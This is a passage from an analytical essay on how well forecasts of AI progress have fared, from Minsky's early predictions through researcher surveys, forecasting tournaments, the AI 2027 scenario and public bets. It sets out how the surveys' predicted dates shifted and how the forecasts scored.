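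Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is at most 30 years, that period ended by 1997. Minsky, who died in 2016, had been more careful in 1961, when he said only that machines *may* surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime".

Critics more often quote a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which the journalist Brad Darrach reported that Minsky had promised a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also got Alan Turing's first name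 wrong, calling him "Ronald", and described a robot as fit to roam the Moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Minsky later said he had really agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who expected an intelligent machine in four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of either man giving such a range before 1977, so Minsky's view in 1970 is uncertain. His 1967 book is better evidence that he was too optimistic, since nobody disputes its wording.

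### Was the whole field overconfident?

Three famous men are too few to represent a field. In 1973 the British researcher Donald Michie published a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Asked when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years.

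The 20-year period ended in 1992 and the 50-year period in 2022. Everyone who chose 20 years or less was wrong. Those who chose 20 to 50 years were also wrong, unless the first version of ChatGPT counts as equal to an adult human. The most popular answer, more than 50 years, may still be right. But 59% expected human-level AI within 50 years, so most of the field was too optimistic, though by much less than Simon.

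The survey cannot show what researchers had thought in 1960. By 1972 they had seen several disappointments, including the end of US government funding for machine translation, and some respondents may once have been optimists. Like those in the AAAI survey, the respondents gave no probabilities for their answers.

There is less evidence from before 1972. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications do not mention how soon human-level AI might come. Optimists had more reason than sceptics to write about it, so published predictions probably make the field look more confident than it was. He found one eminent sceptic, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In 1961 Shannon thought that problems such as recognising patterns might require a new type of computer. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they came at all.

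At the 1961 panel discussion where Shannon spoke, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that his general picture of computers was almost completely false. Pierce, who admitted that he was no expert on them, replied that he was "not at all converted". Minsky offered bets on what an existing computer would eventually be able to do, and Pierce asked how long he would have to wait.

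Pierce was right to hold out, but he was not the only doubter. Shannon's reputation was probably higher than Simon's or Minsky's at the time, so an outsider could have doubted them by deferring to him. Muehlhauser guesses that if he had read for fewer than 15 hours and talked mostly with optimists, he might well have believed the hype. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would have ended up closer to Shannon, especially after the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a detailed critique in 1965. He admits that nobody can really know this in hindsight.

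### The expert-systems boom

Histories of AI often describe a second wave of hype in the early 1980s, followed by a second collapse. The hype was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists to a narrow problem. A company could buy one without having any opinion about human-level AI. One such program, R1, configured orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

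Many researchers were cautious about the boom. Minsky and his colleague Roger Schank complained in 1984 that the new systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques, which had become practical only because computers were cheaper. That year, a panel of senior AI scientists introduced the phrase "AI winter" to warn of what might happen if expectations rose too high.

In a large collection of published forecasts, Muehlhauser found only three predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men extrapolated the growth of computing power until it matched their estimates for the brain, a method that had little to do with expert systems. Muehlhauser calls the evidence mixed. Japan, for example, announced a ten-year plan in 1981 to build intelligent computers, and a 1982 article in *Fortune* opened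 with the question of whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough. But most of that article was about how hard it was to make even simple programs work.

If he is right, the collapse of the expert-systems market is a reason to distrust sales forecasts for new technology, but not a second failed prediction of human-level AI. In that case, the record up to the 1990s contains only one wave of such predictions, made from about 1956 to 1973, largely by people who knew each other. That is weak evidence that forecasts of AGI are always too early.

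### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

In a 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates varied widely, but more than a third were between 16 and 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala found little difference between experts' predictions and other people's, or between predictions that had already failed and those that were still open. They also found no good evidence for the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths.

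It matters more that predictions cluster around twenty years ahead than that past ones failed. If people would predict AGI "in about twenty years" in 1960, 1980 or 2000, whatever the state of the technology, then the same prediction now is almost no evidence about when AGI will come.

Muehlhauser objects that the collection is not very diverse. Of the 65 individual forecasts in a later version of it, he counted 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel held in 2011 and 2012. These three groups account for about 70% of the forecasts. His figures contain a mistake, since he also counts 29 other forecasts, which would bring the total to 75. The three groups' share would then be 61%, which still supports his objection.

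Contractors for an institute with close ties to those futurists collected the forecasts, and Muehlhauser suspects that contractors who knew the machine-learning community would have found different forecasts. The apparent tendency to predict human-level AI in twenty years may therefore partly reflect one social circle and one short period. The similarity between expert and non-expert forecasts is also less surprising if many of the forecasters had been talking to each other.

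### Four large surveys

Surveys can reach researchers who would never publish a prediction. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run four since 2016, inviting people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with the 2016 one.

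The surveys use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to estimate when this would be feasible, not when anyone would adopt it, and to assume that no major disruption held back science. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi points out that this is a very high bar because it covers physical as well as intellectual work. A system could therefore count as AGI by most definitions years before HLMI.

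Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Individual curves differed enormously, so that year may be one that few respondents would have chosen. Other respondents estimated when machines would be able to take over every occupation.

| Survey taken | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that every occupation is automatable | Gap in years |
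|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The newest survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, when its answers were well over 18 months old. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, then removed people it had invited by mistake.

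Between 2016 and 2024, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years passed in that time, so the predicted date moved 19 years earlier. It moved by one year between 2016 and the summer of 2022, then 13 years earlier by October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

Predictions for specific tasks changed much less than those for HLMI. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted dates for 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. Dates in the near future have less room to move, but the difference also suggests that researchers do not predict HLMI by adding up what machines still have to learn.

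Surveyed researchers have been surprised in the same direction several times, and each time their predicted date for human-level AI moved earlier. This is a reason to suspect that they react slowly to new evidence. But a researcher who had good reason to expect to move her date earlier next year should move it now, and the trend alone doesn't prove that the current date is too late or that the next survey will give an earlier one.

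Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, according to Portfolio, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the survey draws its sample from. This could affect the predicted dates. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found that the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at frontier laboratories. If the two groups differ in the same way about HLMI, a more complete sample would give an earlier date. Laboratory staff have seen unreleased systems but also have more to gain from believing in them, so the earlier date would not necessarily be more accurate.

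### Tasks, occupations and wording

In all four surveys, respondents predicted that full automation would become feasible more than fifty years after HLMI. Yet it should be feasible by the time HLMI arrives, if not before, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to take over every occupation.

Researchers who answered the question about occupations had first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last. This probably made them think harder about difficult cases. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, which could also explain part of the difference. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests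 another explanation, that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. This is mistaken, because both questions were only about feasibility. Grace and colleagues admit that they don't know what causes the gap.

A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. In 2023, half of the respondents named the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance within 17 years. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, and their answers gave a 50% chance within 34 years. Grace and colleagues also estimated the timing indirectly by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. At a constant speed, an area that had covered a third of the distance in ten years would need twenty more. The median result was 19 years.

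Researchers from the same population, answering in the same month, gave dates from 2040 to 2116 depending on how the question was worded. Most probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out when they saw the question, as Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition would suggest.

Interpolating from the answers about occupations gives a chance of very roughly 20% by 2047, compared with 50% for HLMI, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either figure. A critic who expects human-level AI twenty years later than 2047 is therefore not contradicting a firm consensus, but she also can't cite 2116 as what experts really think. Even when asked about occupations, respondents gave a 10% chance by 2037. None of these wordings supports the view that human-level AI in the next few decades is practically impossible.

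### Radiologists and self-driving cars

People can check predictions about a single job or product sooner than predictions of human-level AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. The ten years end in late 2026, and hospitals still employ radiologists in large numbers. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. In 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

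Radiologists read scans, but they also advise other doctors and carry out procedures. A program can therefore be excellent at recognising one disease in one type of scan without replacing anybody. Hinton knew a great deal about what neural networks could learn, but his advice about training radiologists also depended on how hospitals work, on which he had no special expertise. Someone could make the same mistake in reverse by inferring from a stable number of radiologists that the software has not improved.

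In October 2016 Elon Musk said that one of his own company's cars, a Tesla, would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls, but none did. In April 2019 he said more than a million Teslas would be able to work as driverless taxis the following year. Tesla opened a small taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in each car to supervise.

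Musk had an obvious incentive to be optimistic, because Tesla was selling a package called Full Self-Driving years before its cars could do what the name implied. In 2020, its rival Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona. So driverless taxis did exist by Musk's date, but on a much smaller scale than he had predicted, and Tesla wasn't running them.

Hinton and Musk are only two people, and critics remember their predictions because they were so wrong. But Grace and colleagues found a similar tendency among ordinary researchers, whose predicted dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople were all later in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. Only the predicted date for automating AI researchers moved earlier.

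### The newest forecasts

Forecasters now disagree by more than twenty years, partly because they are forecasting different things. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which computer scientists, economists and other specialists answer questions about AI every month. In spring 2026 the panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel's members would agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a system better than 90% of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median date as 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

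These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance of that and, if it happens, a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2050. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. A newspaper that reported 2050 as the year when AGI becomes more likely than not would therefore be giving too early a date.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has two much-cited questions about AGI. In July 2026, the community's date was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). To count as weakly general, a single system must pass several tests, including learning to play an old video game and a form of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. The second question has harder tests, such as assembling a model car from instructions.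 A system could pass all these tests and still be unable to do many people's jobs, so the Metaculus dates can be much earlier than the expert panel's without contradicting them.

In a poll that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026, 22.3% of 103 AI researchers said that AGI already exists, another 43.7% expected it within five years, and 52.4% thought it would need a fundamental discovery. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, gives its definition of AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. The poll was small and online, so it deserves little weight, but some respondents must have thought both that AGI needs a fundamental discovery and that it already exists or will arrive within five years.

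The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed development. They roughly mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on its automated researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

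The group has moved its predicted dates both later and earlier. It became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress in 2027. By December it had a more cautious model, which predicted an automated coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, as the Japanese editor 一色 reported in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る*. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave slightly earlier dates again.

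The biggest reason for the November change was a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The chance of a figure that high by November was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their August model.

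They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, and in these the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. This is reasonable if the model is roughly right, but the model becomes more doubtful when something happens that it gave less than a 4% chance, and nobody has tested the few simulated futures that remain. For this reason the group also used simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several of these share the weakness of depending on METR's estimate or on what AI companies report about themselves.

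In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi, who also commented on the 2023 survey, agrees that predicted dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report, and thinks many are only now taking account of evidence they should have used months ago.

Unlike most predictions since 1957, this one can be checked soon. If no such system exists at the end of 2027, the forecast will count against the group, unless companies or governments have deliberately slowed development. A deliberate slowdown would mean that the forecast's main condition had not been met, making the forecasters' accuracy much harder to judge.

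## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Nobody knows yet whose date for AGI is right, but many smaller forecasts about AI can now be checked. Since 2016, several organisations have asked people to predict test scores, company revenues and other results that anyone can look up afterwards. Most forecasters expected language models to improve more slowly than they did. Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI's effects outside such tests.

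### How to score a forecast

The usual measure for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, the same squared distance from the truth that showed the benefit of averaging Adam's and Beatrice's credences about the oak. Suppose somebody gives an event a probability of 80%:

- If it happens, her score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it doesn't, her score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100% to sound decisive, she can expect 0.30.

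Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the forecasts that 421 people made for 2025. Three questions were about whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three levels, so the scores were 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. They average 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. But the weapons question accounts for nearly two thirds of the total, and three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill.

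Forecasters who predict a quantity, such as a test score, assign probabilities to the possible values. If they are well calibrated, the result should exceed their 95th percentile only about one time in twenty.

### A contest on mathematics and general knowledge

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a company that pays forecasters for accuracy. Two of his questions were about language models' performance on MATH, a set of problems from high-school math competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions ranging from high-school to postgraduate level. The best model could then solve about 7% of the MATH problems. Steinhardt's group, which created MATH, had written that scale alone would not bring substantial progress if current trends continued.

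The Hypermind forecasters predicted a score of 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was 68% (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). They also somewhat underestimated progress in recognising actions in videos, but overestimated how quickly image classifiers would become resistant to deliberately misleading pictures.

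Luck made the error on MATH look larger, because Google published the 50.3% result on the day of the deadline. The result came from Minerva, a Google language model with further training on mathematical text. Hypermind's software also limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities. Neither factor excuses the separate forecast that Steinhardt bought for about $2,500 from Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a good record. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026, four years after the deadline.

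Steinhardt would have done worse than Hypermind, since he had found its MATH forecasts surprisingly high. In July 2022 he published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result (69.6%) fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result (86.4%) at the 66th, both close to the middle. Hypermind again missed MMLU badly, with a median forecast of 72.5%, even though Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing models' methods should already give about 74%.

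Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, ranked Metaculus and himself about equal in first place, followed by the AI specialists in another tournament, that tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind. He concluded that experts forecast better when they write down probabilities and have a reason to be accurate than when they talk casually. The ranking is based on only two questions, but Steinhardt had also published his reasoning in advance, and he had correctly expected most of the gain on MMLU to come from larger models.

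### Milestones in the researcher surveys

Machine-learning researchers have also made forecasts in AI Impacts' surveys. In 2016 and 2022, respondents predicted when AI would reach the same 32 milestones, including writing a high-school history essay. Alexander checked their median dates in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The 2016 dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others, and AI reached the essay milestone in exactly the predicted year, 2023. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, games and robotics had advanced more slowly than the 2016 respondents expected, while language and programming had advanced faster.

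The 2022 respondents did much worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones had been reached, all earlier than the median respondent had predicted. One was winning at professional poker, which respondents expected in 2027 but a program had already done in 2019. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey closed, though respondents had expected them to take four to ten years.

Respondents to the 2022 survey had given eight of the nine milestones reached less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. If the respondents had been well calibrated, we would expect at most about three such surprises among 32 milestones. No milestone arrived late, but this means little because none of the survey's median dates had passed in 2023.

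Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds right for the task's difficulty. Between the two surveys, six years apart, the typical predicted date moved three years later. A person who always says "seven years" will seem to have foreseen anything that takes seven years, so some of the success in 2016 was probably luck.

### AI specialists against superforecasters

In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to persuade each other in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities the two groups assigned to what happened in AI.

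| What happened | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Dividing the specialists' probability by the superforecasters' gives likelihood ratios of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 for the four outcomes. If the four outcomes were independent tests, multiplying these ratios would favor the specialists by about 65 to 1.

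But the four outcomes all depended largely on how fast language models would improve, so anyone who underestimated that would do badly on every question. If the four questions amount to a single test, the specialists' advantage is closer to the typical ratio, about 2.8 to 1. The formula for the effective number of experts also works for questions. If forecasting errors on any two questions have a correlation of 0.8, four questions count as 4/(1 + 3 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent ones. Someone who correctly predicts ten test scores in one year may therefore have judged only the overall rate of improvement correctly.

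The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons. On climate technology, the specialists' optimism made their forecasts less accurate. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The AI specialists may have done better partly because they expected rapid progress in a field that happened to progress rapidly.

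Individually, neither specialists nor superforecasters beat the mechanical rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of many participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

Sempere warns in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that forecasters who expect little change can earn a good record until something important happens. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of striking each year, and it strikes in the fiftieth year. A forecaster who said 0% every year has the better score for the first 49 years. Over all fifty, his average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.0200, compared with 0.0196 for someone who correctly said 2%. Their scores barely differ even after the disaster, so a good record on uneventful questions is weak evidence of judgement about rare changes.

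Deferring to the superforecasters may have made the specialists less accurate. Both groups' final forecasts put the cost of the most expensive training run of 2030 at about $100 million to $180 million. A reader who examined the tournament's report for a discussion of the Planned Obsolescence post said the specialists had started with much higher figures and lowered them after talking to the superforecasters. In 2023 Altman said that training GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million.

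### Test scores and the wider world

Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on Metaculus with questions on a broader range of topics, including the number of AI papers, the power of the largest computers and the market value of technology companies. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated scores on AI tests and overestimated growth in computing power and publications. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but chance could explain that error.

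Prieto is cautious about concluding that AI gets better at tests faster than people expect while its effects on the world arrive more slowly. The number of papers that appear in six months depends partly on conference deadlines, and many of the largest supercomputers run physical simulations, not AI. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT came out or soon afterwards. About 70% of the forecasts were better than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers, but the forecasters did worse on these AI questions than on Metaculus's other questions about quantities. Forecasts were no more accurate on questions with more forecasters, which is what one would expect if the forecasters' errors were correlated.

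Epoch AI's review of 2025 is a better test because it covers the period after ChatGPT's release and includes revenue. Its 421 forecasters were mostly enthusiasts who had heard of the survey through a newsletter or social media. Half expected HLMI by 2030.

| Result for 2025 | Median forecast | Actual result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost none |
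| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Cybench, computer-security competitions | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| OSWorld, ordinary tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% | Too high |

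Epoch AI considers the test forecasts mostly good. The revenue error is more surprising, because these forecasters were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of $6.4 billion. But many of them assumed revenue would triple at most, which would have given only $19.2 billion even from the correct figure. Actual revenue grew to about 4.8 times its starting level.

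So forecasters do not always overestimate AI's economic effects. They overestimated public concern and underestimated revenue, though revenue does not measure how much more work the customers got done. A critic who calls AI's practical value disappointing should therefore specify a measure, because customers' spending has grown much faster than even enthusiasts expected.

### How AI 2027 has held up so far

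*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than actually happened on most of the quantities it forecast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, averaged across types of prediction. At that pace, an event that the scenario puts two years away would take about three years.

The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. AI also sped up research at the companies less than predicted, partly because the authors had overestimated how much it was already helping when they wrote. OpenAI's revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The authors judged most of their descriptive predictions correct, such as that assistants for everyday tasks would be unreliable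 and that coding programs would work increasingly independently, though some of these predictions were already close to true when they were made.

The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the overall grade depends on how they combine the results. Counting all fifteen predictions equally would have given an average pace of 75% or a median of 84%, because seven of them were about computing power. The forecasters chose the less favorable figure and explained why.

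In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. They had also removed old predictions from the calculation, including those about test scores in mid-2025, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean progress had sped up. Their largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in public opinion. They had also expected China to merge its leading AI projects by mid-2026, and saw no sign that it had.

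Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, published an earlier scenario in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises its accuracy but lists several errors. Kokotajlo predicted that American limits on chip exports to China would come in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. He expected AI to first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. The writer of the post helped to produce *AI 2027*, so he isn't an impartial judge. People also remember the 2021 scenario because it did well, so it may not be typical of such forecasts. There is less evidence so far on *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades three of its main predictions as on track and one as wrong, and considers the other four undecided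 or too early to judge.

### The newest verdicts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups' forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, you would have forecast well by assuming that whatever the company heads promised within six months would take six to eighteen months. He says he also expected too little, although critics had accused him of believing the companies' hype.

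Even forecasters with good records can underestimate AI progress. Ajeya Cotra came third among Epoch AI's 421 forecasters for 2025. In January 2026 she predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that her figure already looked clearly too low by early March.

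Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Real research work is messier than test tasks, and AI can only handle much shorter pieces of it. He finds that the length of task AI could complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's measurements would predict. He praises the forecasters but thinks they had to rely on tests because they lacked data on real work.

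Todd and Naam could both be right. A forecaster can underestimate the next test score and overestimate how useful the model will be to a research team, because tests favour tasks that a computer can grade. If the gap between scores and usefulness keeps growing, as Naam says it has, even an accurate extrapolation of test results will predict automated research too early. His data cover only a few months and come from companies that choose what to publish, so the trend needs confirmation.

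### Public bets

A bet makes forecasters pay for being wrong, and its odds reveal something about their credences. Suppose you risk an amount *s* to win an amount *w*, and you think your chance of winning is *p*. Your average gain is *pw* − (1 − *p*)*s*, which is positive only if

*p* > *s* / (*s* + *w*).

At even odds this break-even probability is 50%.

In December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about ten tasks. They include following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. For the bet to be worth taking at these stakes, Brundage must think AI has more than about a 91%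 chance of succeeding (20,000/22,000), while Marcus needs to think only that it has more than about a 9% chance of falling short.

The deadline has not passed, but Marcus also made an interim prediction that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review, judges that he was right. Most of the other predictions about 2025 that it checks were too optimistic, including Musk's that AI would probably be smarter than any single human and Amodei's that it would soon write 90% of code. The review warns that people who expect dramatic results are more likely to make notable predictions. This may explain why so many of the predictions it checks were too optimistic, while forecasts in the tournaments, where everybody was asked the same questions, were mostly not optimistic enough.

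Another bet, made in 2025, is between the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu and the mathematician Daniel Litt. Besiroglu bet that within five years AI would be able to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for at most $100,000 each. He has 3 to 1 odds in his favour, so he breaks even at a 25% chance of winning and could rationally accept even if he thought he would probably lose. Both should take the bet even if they hardly disagree, for example if Besiroglu puts the chance at 26% and Litt puts it at 24%.

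In the oldest of these bets, made in 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Each staked $10,000 for charity, so the break-even probability is 50% for both. Three judges each question every candidate for two hours, and to pass, the machine must fool at least two of them and be ranked at least as human as most of its human rivals. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that a model told to play a character passed for human in 73% of five-minute conversations. That doesn't settle the bet, because the bet's test is much stricter, but it makes Kurzweil's side look much more plausible than it did in 2002.

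The economist Bryan Caplan had won all of his more than twenty settled public bets, which were on other subjects, when he bet against AI. In January 2023, after ChatGPT had earned a D on one of his exams, he bet Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, that no AI would get an A on at least five of six such exams by the end of January 2029. Two months later GPT-4 got an A on the same exam, and Caplan admitted that he would probably lose.

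A bet shows at most that both people found the terms acceptable, not that either had good reasons. If Brundage is right to be 92% confident, he still has an 8% chance of losing, so a loss wouldn't show that his estimate was bad. People may also bet for publicity or to benefit a charity, so the break-even probability may be only a rough guide to what they believe. Those who expect the most extreme outcomes have little reason to bet. Sempere points out that money is worth less to someone who expects AI to bring unimaginable wealth, and nobody can collect on a bet that AI will kill everyone.

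### Whom to trust on which question

For next year's test scores, the best starting point is the recent trend, which individual tournament participants failed to beat. AI specialists who write down probabilities deserve more weight than superforecasters, at least about language models. But the median of a varied group is safer than one person's forecast, because nobody knows in advance which person will be most accurate. An outsider could also consult AI forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten AI programs did almost as well on Metaculus as ten professional forecasters, with a difference far too small to be statistically significant.

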